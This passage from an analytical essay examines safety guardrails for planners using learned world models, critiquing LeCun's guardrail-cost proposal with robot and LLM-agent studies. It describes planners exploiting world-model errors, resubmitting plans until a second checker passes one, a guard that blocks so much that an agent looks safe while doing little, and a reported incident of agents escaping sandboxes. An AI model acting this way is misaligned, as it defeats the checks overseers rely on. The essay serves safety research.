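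With a margin of at least 10 cm, the learned barrier gave useful warnings of violations. When a plan met the barrier in the model, a violation followed within ten steps about 1 time in 2,000, compared with about 1 in 30 when the plan failed it. Between 93% and 98% of each planner's violations came after a plan that had failed the barrier. This was also true for MPPI and CEM, so the warnings do not depend on SCP.

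Most violations therefore happened when the planner had no plan that passed its own checks and carried one out anyway. Younger's robot has no fallback for these steps, which the paper lists as a limitation. A fallback might prevent many of the violations, but nobody has tested how many. A warning a few steps ahead may come too late for a moving robot to stop. A fallback would also often act unnecessarily, since about 29 of every 30 warnings were not followed by a violation within ten steps. Over 720 episodes, SCP with a sampled start had 12 violations without any warning.

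Younger then checked whether gradient search exploits the model more than sampling does, by comparing each plan's predicted return with the return the robot then received. For 10-step plans, the predictions were too high by 2.05 to 2.19 on average, depending on the planner. The average overestimate for SCP with a sampled start was within the samplers' range. Much of the overestimation comes from training, which deliberately fits the value network to the better outcomes in the data.

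This seems to contradict the growing gap that Agrawal and colleagues found, but their gradient search started from random actions and used a model without smoothing. Younger's planner starts from a sampled plan, keeps each step small and uses smooth networks. Any of these differences could limit exploitation. The robot also has only two controls, and the resulting small search space could have the same effect.

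The test is also limited as evidence about safety because it measures predicted reward, not predicted distance to hazards. It uses only steps at least 299 steps before the end of an episode, so it excludes the approach to every violation. At this plan length, SCP started from its previous plan was the least optimistic planner but had by far the most violations, so optimism about reward is a poor guide to safety.

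### Planning with a learned policy as backup

A learned policy can serve as the fallback that Younger's robot lacks. During training in *SafeDreamer* (2023), the robot takes each action from either a policy trained to limit violations or a planner based on constrained CEM. It records the results and later retrains the world model on them. Retraining can correct errors that lead to a bad action, but only after the robot has taken that action.

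*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) presents SPOWL, a system that uses an explicit test to choose between a planner's action and a policy's. SPOWL first predicts the reward and cost of action sequences that the policy suggests. It then looks for three-step plans with at least the average predicted reward and at most the average predicted cost. The robot carries out the plan's first action only if that action's estimated long-term reward is no lower than that of the policy's action and its estimated cost is no higher. Otherwise, the robot follows the policy.

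SPOWL's thresholds change as the policy improves. A strict fixed limit on long-term cost kept the robot from exploring and learning, while a loose one caused many violations. Limiting only the cost over the next three steps was also unreliable, because the planner could detect a hazard too late. But SPOWL's thresholds only require a plan to look as safe as the policy, so they give little protection early in training, when the policy is unsafe. The estimates used to choose between the plan and the policy also come from learned networks, so an error can lead SPOWL to choose the plan.

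Latyshev and colleagues compared SPOWL with SafeDreamer and TD-MPC2, a planner that ignores safety, on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Each entry gives the average reward and then the average cost per episode, where cost is summed over unsafe steps.

| Task | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 27.5 / 52.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 5.2 / 0 | 27.4 / 179.0 |
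| PointPush1 | 18.7 / 1.8 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 20.8 / 34.2 |
| PointButton1 | 10.0 / 5.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 33.4 / 103.3 |
| CarGoal1 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 6.6 / 0 | 34.8 / 51.2 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 0 | 27.9 / 72.6 |
| AntGoal1 | 38.9 / 2.0 | 0.2 / 0 | 61.0 / 70.9 |

SPOWL's cost was at least 94% lower than TD-MPC2's on every task, but its reward was also 2% to 70% lower. SafeDreamer had a lower cost on five of the seven tasks, but on three of those it earned almost no reward, and a robot that hardly moves towards its goal meets few hazards. SafeDreamer could not start collecting data on AntGoal1 because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps and that task can end sooner. These averages don't measure how often an episode contains a violation, so they can't be compared with Younger's rates.

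The plan supplied more than 60% of SPOWL's actions. Using only the policy or only the plan gave worse results overall, although planning alone did well in tasks with simple dynamics. Safety also depended on how SPOWL combined its ensemble's estimates of long-term cost. Training on the lowest estimate made the networks underestimate danger, and the robot caused many violations. Training on the highest made the robot too cautious to perform well, so Latyshev and colleagues used the average. The worst-case rule in robust CEM has the same drawback as the highest estimate, since a larger ensemble is more likely to contain a network that predicts danger where there is none.

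SPOWL committed many violations in training before it reached its low final costs. Its training cost on PointGoal1 averaged 0.0133 per step, or about 66,500 in total over five million steps of simulated driving. Training the model for Younger's planner caused no new violations, but the recordings it learned from contained many. Only 329 of the 3,442 recorded trajectories for PointGoal2 ran to the end without a violation.

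## The argument that guardrail costs make an AI system safe

Yann LeCun argues that fixed guardrail costs would make AI systems safe. His argument depends on a planner that searches a learned world model, so the failures of robot planners are directly relevant to it.

### LeCun's proposal

LeCun outlined the design in 2022, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a system in which a perception module estimates the state of the world and a world model predicts how a sequence of actions would change it. A cost module turns the predictions into a single number, and an actor searches for the actions that minimise it. The system carries out the first action, then plans again. One part of the cost is hard-wired, and training cannot change it. Another part, the critic, is a trained network that predicts future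 values of the hard-wired cost.

In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) separates a task cost from guardrail costs. The task cost measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. The guardrail costs are immutable and apply to every state on the predicted path. LeCun describes the scheme as identical to model predictive control and concludes that guardrails can make AI systems "safe by construction".

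The slides list gradient-based methods, graph search, dynamic programming, A* and Monte Carlo tree search as ways to search for actions. Dynamic programming and A*, a form of graph search, can find the lowest-cost plan exactly if there are few enough possible states. But a learned model may describe the state with 24 numbers, and allowing ten values for each gives 10^24 states. Monte Carlo tree search samples the more promising branches of the tree of possible actions, so it can miss a safe branch. The 2022 design makes every module differentiable so that the actor can use gradient-based methods, which cope best with many variables but can stop at local solutions.

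Minimising the combined costs treats the guardrails as penalties:

```
minimise    task cost + guardrail costs at steps 1 to N
```

LeCun has also described something stricter. In the conversation transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said that the system "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails". To a control engineer, "subject to" means a hard constraint:

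```
minimise    task cost
subject to  guardrail cost ≤ limit at every step
```

Even a perfect optimiser can return different plans for these two problems. Suppose a harmful plan has a task cost of 1 and a guardrail cost of 8, while a harmless plan has a task cost of 12 and a guardrail cost of 0. The totals are 9 and 12, so the optimiser selects the harmful plan in the first problem. In the second, it selects the harmless plan if the limit is low enough.

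Doubling the guardrail cost would correct this case by making the totals 17 and 12. But a penalty is exact only if its weight exceeds what the system could gain by breaking the rule, and that gain will vary widely across a general assistant's tasks. A guardrail cost that jumps to infinity where harm begins would act as a hard constraint, but it would give a gradient-based planner no slope to follow.

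### The four premises

LeCun does not set out his safety argument step by step, but it needs four premises:

1. The guardrail costs are high on every harmful outcome.
2. The world model predicts those outcomes whenever a plan would cause them.
3. The optimiser returns a plan with an acceptably low guardrail cost.
4. The system carries out only such plans.

LeCun accepts that nobody yet knows how to write costs that cover every harm. He told the 2025 audience that designing the objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem", though he considers it feasible. His slides compare the task to making laws. Lawmaking has a similar difficulty, because people find loopholes and legislators often learn of them only afterwards.

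Prediction is central to LeCun's case for the design. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he said that choosing an action without being able to predict its consequences might be dangerous. But his world model predicts an abstract representation of the future, and Meta AI explains that the encoder may drop information that is difficult to predict. Some harms depend on things that are difficult to predict, such as how a distressed person will react to a message. If the representation leaves out that reaction, a guardrail cost computed from it cannot penalize the harm, even though the cost is fixed.

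The slides suggest handling uncertainty by planning for either the average or the worst case. Suppose a plan has a 1% chance of a disaster with a guardrail cost of 100, and otherwise has no guardrail cost. If the limit is 2, planning for the average case would allow this plan because its average cost is 1, while planning for the worst case would reject it. But if the model gives every plan some small chance of disaster, planning for the worst case rejects all of them.

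### Finding a harmless plan

Evidence from robots suggests that the optimiser may not return an acceptable plan. Gradient-based solvers can stop at infeasible points, and sampling planners can miss every safe plan or average safe plans into an unsafe one. These failures occurred in problems with a few controls and a horizon of seconds, whereas a general assistant would have to plan over far more possibilities. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun himself says that search is intractable most of the time.

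He proposes handling long plans with a hierarchy. In his example, a traveller in a New York office wants to reach Paris. The top level plans to get to the airport and catch a plane, and lower levels plan how to reach the street and find a taxi. Guardrails apply at every level. The hierarchy makes each search smaller, but the lower levels may have no harmless way to carry out a plan that looks harmless at the top. If the top level allows twenty minutes to reach the airport, every route that meets the deadline may require speeding. The lower level would then have to reject the subgoal and make the top level plan again. If it only minimises the sum of its costs, it may instead return a route that requires speeding.

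Repeating the search also makes an error more likely. LeCun makes a similar argument against language models in his slides. If each word has an independent probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n words is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. By the same formula, if each of his planner's searches has an independent 0.1% chance of returning a harmful plan, the chance that 1,000 searches all return harmless ones is 37%. The formula overstates the risk in both cases, because a planner can often correct an error at the next step and a language model can correct an earlier mistake.

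### Why minimising does not rule out harmful plans

Even with perfect costs and predictions, a system that minimises cost can carry out an unacceptable plan, because it uses the best plan its search has found, however bad that plan is. If the search finds three plans with similar task costs and guardrail costs of 40, 55 and 90, the system carries out the plan with a guardrail cost of 40, even if an acceptable cost would be 1. Younger's robot had no fallback and likewise carried out plans that had failed its learned barrier.

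The system therefore needs a separate rule:

```
if guardrail cost ≤ limit at every step:   carry out the plan
otherwise:                                 use the fallback
```

This rule is the best reply to the evidence about optimisers, because checking a plan usually takes far less work than finding one. LeCun and Manyika discuss the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 61 million billion possible trips, but measuring the length of one takes only 20 additions. Proving that a trip is the shortest is hard, but a safety check only has to establish that the guardrail cost is below the limit.

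With such a check, a weak optimiser makes the system less useful rather than less safe, as long as the check is accurate and the fallback is safe. The system can still become much less useful. If 5% of searches fail and the system replans ten times a second, it refuses a plan every two seconds on average. Designers may then be tempted to loosen the check, as Lunardi and colleagues did when one of their checks stopped a robot arm too often.

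### Checking a plan with the model that produced it

The check detects unsafe plans that result from averaging or an unfinished solve, and plans that incur a guardrail cost in exchange for a better task result. It cannot detect an error in the world model if it uses the same model as the planner, because that model will make the same prediction for the same plan.

In the earlier example of 20 unsafe shortcuts, there is a 97% chance that at least one looks safe, and checking the chosen shortcut again with the same model does not lower that chance. A second model with independent errors of the same size would pass the chosen shortcut only 16% of the time, reducing the overall chance of carrying out an unsafe shortcut to 15%.

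But if the planner responds to each refusal by submitting another shortcut until one passes, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes both models is 40%. The second model is then part of the search, and the planner can select plans that exploit the second model's errors too. A designer can limit this by allowing only one or two attempts before the fallback takes over.

Real models are also rarely independent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that shared representations and training data can make several components fail together. They add that when a world model evaluates another system, the value of the evidence depends on how independent the two are.

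### When refusing is unsafe

A system that refuses a plan still has to do something. A robot arm on a bench can usually stop, but a car in a fast lane or an aircraft in flight cannot stop safely. The system can keep following its previous plan only while that plan remains safe.

Stopping or doing nothing can also cause harm in software systems. An agent that moves customer records between two databases may leave some records in neither if it stops halfway. A system that adjusts a patient's medication may do harm by leaving the dose unchanged. The guardrail costs therefore have to apply to the fallback as well as to the plan.

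Designers can sometimes prepare a safe fallback in advance. A database transaction, for example, undoes all its changes unless the last step succeeds. More generally, the system could take an action only if a safe fallback will still be available afterwards, the idea behind recursive feasibility. This is harder for actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending an email. In an unfamiliar situation, an assistant must again rely on the learned model to judge whether a fallback is safe.

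### A statistical guarantee for a learned model

One way to deal with model errors is to measure them and keep a margin large enough to cover most of them. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a planner that works from camera images. The planner's world model compresses the images into a short list of numbers and predicts how these numbers change with each action. A second network classifies the resulting states as safe or unsafe.

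The margins come from conformal prediction, which uses past errors to bound the next one. Suppose the designers have 99 errors from calibration data, and the next error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. The next error then has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99. For a ten-step plan with a total failure probability of 10%, Nath and colleagues allow 1% per step, so the bound in this example would be the largest of the 99 errors.

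The planner then computes a tube, the set of states that the system could reach if every prediction error stayed within its bound. It also plans how to correct deviations, which keeps the tube narrow. The whole tube has to satisfy the constraints and stay in a region that covers about 90% of the calibration states.

Nath and colleagues prove that the system stays in the tube with at least the chosen probability, but the proof depends on demanding assumptions. One is exchangeability, meaning that errors during planning must follow the same pattern as the calibration errors. An optimiser can break this assumption by favouring plans with unusual errors. Staying near the calibration data reduces the problem, but the planner can still favour nearby states whose errors benefit the plan. The calibration data also come from the same expert recordings as the training data, and any overlap would make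 the measured errors too small.

The theorem also assumes that the controller keeps a linearised version of the system in the tube for every error within the bounds. In practice, the planner starts from an MPPI plan and runs only one SQP step each time it plans, so it may stop before the plan meets all the constraints.

The guarantee is weak even if the assumptions hold. Nath and colleagues set the allowed failure probability to 10% in two tasks and 40% in the third, where two robot arms move a rope. For the rope task, the theorem therefore guarantees at best a 60% chance that a plan stays in its tube. The guarantee also covers only one plan of five or ten steps. If each step is allowed a 1% chance of failure, the allowances add up to 100% after 100 steps, and the bound no longer guarantees anything. The classifier has a separate error allowance.

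The measured results are much better than the guarantee. In Reacher, a two-joint arm has to avoid a range of angles. In Cube, a robot has to move a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 cm. In Rope, arms have to lift a rope over a bump. The table gives the percentage of simulated runs without a violation, from about 35 runs for each planner and task.

| Planner | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
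| Constraints with margins for model errors | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Constraints without these margins, kept near the calibration data | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| Constraints without either protection | 100% | 25% | 78% |
| Learned filter with a learned fallback | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| Penalty for leaving known safe states | 0% | 0% | 57% |
| No constraints | 0% | 0% | 54% |

The Cube results are strong evidence against relying only on constraints in a learned model. The planner minimised its cost subject to a guardrail, as LeCun proposes, but it violated the guardrail in more than two thirds of runs when it had no margins for model errors. With those margins and the planned corrections that go with them, it violated the guardrail in 6% of runs.

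The planner with the penalty was hardly safer than one with no constraints. It is the closest in the table to LeCun's sum of costs, but it penalised distance from safe training examples rather than the forbidden states. Penalising those states directly might work better.

The learned filter replaces the planner's action when it predicts danger. It worked perfectly on Reacher and failed in every run on Cube. On Rope, it was safe in 13 of 35 runs, compared with 19 of 35 for the planner without the filter. That difference could be due to chance, but the filter clearly did not help. Nath and colleagues attribute the collisions to a learned value function that could not distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

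Even the perfect scores are compatible with a true violation rate of about 8%. The planner with margins took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step, but the Cube and Rope recordings have 20 steps per second, so the simulator had to wait for the planner. On real arms, Nath and colleagues tested only the version without safety constraints.

### Whether a stronger optimiser helps

A stronger optimiser is more likely to find a harmless plan, but also more likely to find a harmful one that the model wrongly predicts to be harmless. Suppose a planner draws plans at random and carries out the best-looking one that passes the model's check for harm. Suppose also that 1 plan in 1,000 is harmless, and 1 in 100,000 is harmful but passes the check and looks better than all the harmless plans.

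| Plans drawn | Chance of drawing a harmless plan | Chance of carrying out a harmful plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 10% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

More search helps until the planner reliably finds a harmless plan, and after that it only adds risk. If the planner instead carried out the first plan that passed, the risk would stay at or below about 1% however many plans it could draw. The plan would be less effective, though, because the planner would stop looking for improvements. LeCun's slides list the underlying problem, "preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space", among those still to solve.

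The measurements so far are mixed. Nath and colleagues' gradient-based planner reached the goal in 83.5% of runs on Reacher without constraints, compared with 57% for the cross-entropy method on the same model. But the gradient-based planner also took six times as long per step, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of gradients. In the other studies of learned models, more search helped Shen and colleagues' robots, eventually made Pham and Bera's planner less successful, and did not reduce violations in Younger's tests.

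### Predictive guardrails for language-model agents

Developers already use predictions to check the actions of language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools or controlling simulated robots. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such checks in two safety environments, HarnessAudit for digital workflows and IS-Bench for simulated household tasks. A language model served as the world model, describing the likely consequences of each proposed action.

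They compared agents without predictions, agents that could ask for a prediction and were free to ignore it, and agents whose actions a guard could block. After a block, the agent proposed another action, which the guard also checked. The workflow score measures how well the agent kept to rules about tools, data and information sharing, from 0 to 100. The household score is the percentage of runs in which the agent completed its task and passed the safety checks. Each entry gives the results without predictions, with optional predictions and with blocking.

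| Agent | Office workflows | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

Relying more on predictions did not steadily improve safety. Optional predictions lowered the workflow score for two of the four agents. Blocking raised it for all four, which supports checking and refusing, but three of them completed less of their tasks. In the household tasks, blocking raised Gemini's score but lowered the other three agents' scores.

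Some of the household differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested a prediction in these tasks, yet its score fell by 5.5 points when predictions were available. Gemini's gain of 12.6 points is more convincing than the small losses of Qwen and GPT-5.6-Terra.

Unreliable predictions are one reason for the mixed results. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on recorded runs and found that a model could be accurate overall while missing many risky actions. Several models missed more risky actions when predicting further ahead.

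But better predictions may not be enough. In the workflow test with Qwen, Zhao and colleagues replaced the predicted consequences with real ones by running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 with predictions. Checking one action accurately does not prevent a later action from causing harm, so the check has to cover the whole plan.

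An agent can also score high on safety by doing very little. When Zhao and colleagues inverted the guard's predictions, Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, but its task completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. On safety alone, the inverted guard would rank above the working one. It probably blocked so many ordinary actions that the agent had few chances to break a rule.

These checks also required much more computation. Blocking increased the number of tokens, the units of text a language model processes, to 6.3 times the original in office workflows and 3.2 times in household tasks. A check takes little computation when it only evaluates a formula, but not when another large model has to reason about each action.

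The study is only indirect evidence about LeCun's design. Its agents did not minimise a fixed cost over a sequence of actions, and he has long argued that language models cannot plan properly. The study does test the separate idea of predicting consequences and refusing actions that look harmful, which his design would also need.

### The comparison with aircraft

LeCun expects AI to become safe the way aircraft did. In the 2025 conversation, he said an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous as the next jetliner is to blow up, and he credited aircraft safety to decades of refinement. In Seoul in October 2026 he went further, saying that with proper safety standards AI development is safer than building jets, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

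The comparison has some merit. Engineers made aircraft reliable through testing, backup systems and accident investigations, without first proving that nothing could go wrong. LeCun also expects gradual progress, with systems reaching the level of a rat or a cat before that of a human, which would leave time to find and fix faults. Engineering helped a great deal in the Cube experiment, where margins and planned corrections raised the share of safe runs from 31% to 94%.

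Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, who moderated the 2025 conversation, objected that aviation is among the most regulated industries, while AI has little regulation. LeCun replied that medical and driving systems already need testing and official approval, but that chatbots don't need them because their risk of causing major harm is small. That reply does not settle what rules a general-purpose planner would need, since such a planner could act in many areas at once.

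It is also harder to show by testing that a planner is safe than that an aircraft is. To show by testing alone that a system fails less than once in a million runs, with 95% confidence, engineers need about three million runs without a failure. *Pixels to Proofs* has about 35 per task. Aircraft engineers can supplement tests with well-understood physics and measurements of individual parts, while a learned world model offers much less of either. An optimiser also searches for plans with low predicted costs, including those that the model has got wrong, whereas the loads from a storm are not selected to match engineers' underestimates.

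LeCun's response to recent incidents raises the same issue. In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called cases such as the July 2026 hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "totally preventable". He blamed badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the agents. He repeated the point in Seoul, saying that better system architecture and safety engineering could control the risks, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026).

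The incidents do not test his proposal, because the agents were not planners with guardrail costs. But like guardrail costs, the sandboxes were barriers that designers expected to hold, and the agents got through gaps in them while pursuing their tasks. A guardrail cost with a gap could fail in the same way.

LeCun writes in his slides that the way to solve the alignment problem, making AI systems pursue what people intend, is "through trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems". This works if the sandbox contains the system and people can recover from the errors. Critics who fear catastrophic outcomes doubt that both conditions will hold for very capable systems. Forlini notes that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, are deeply concerned about the risks of AI.
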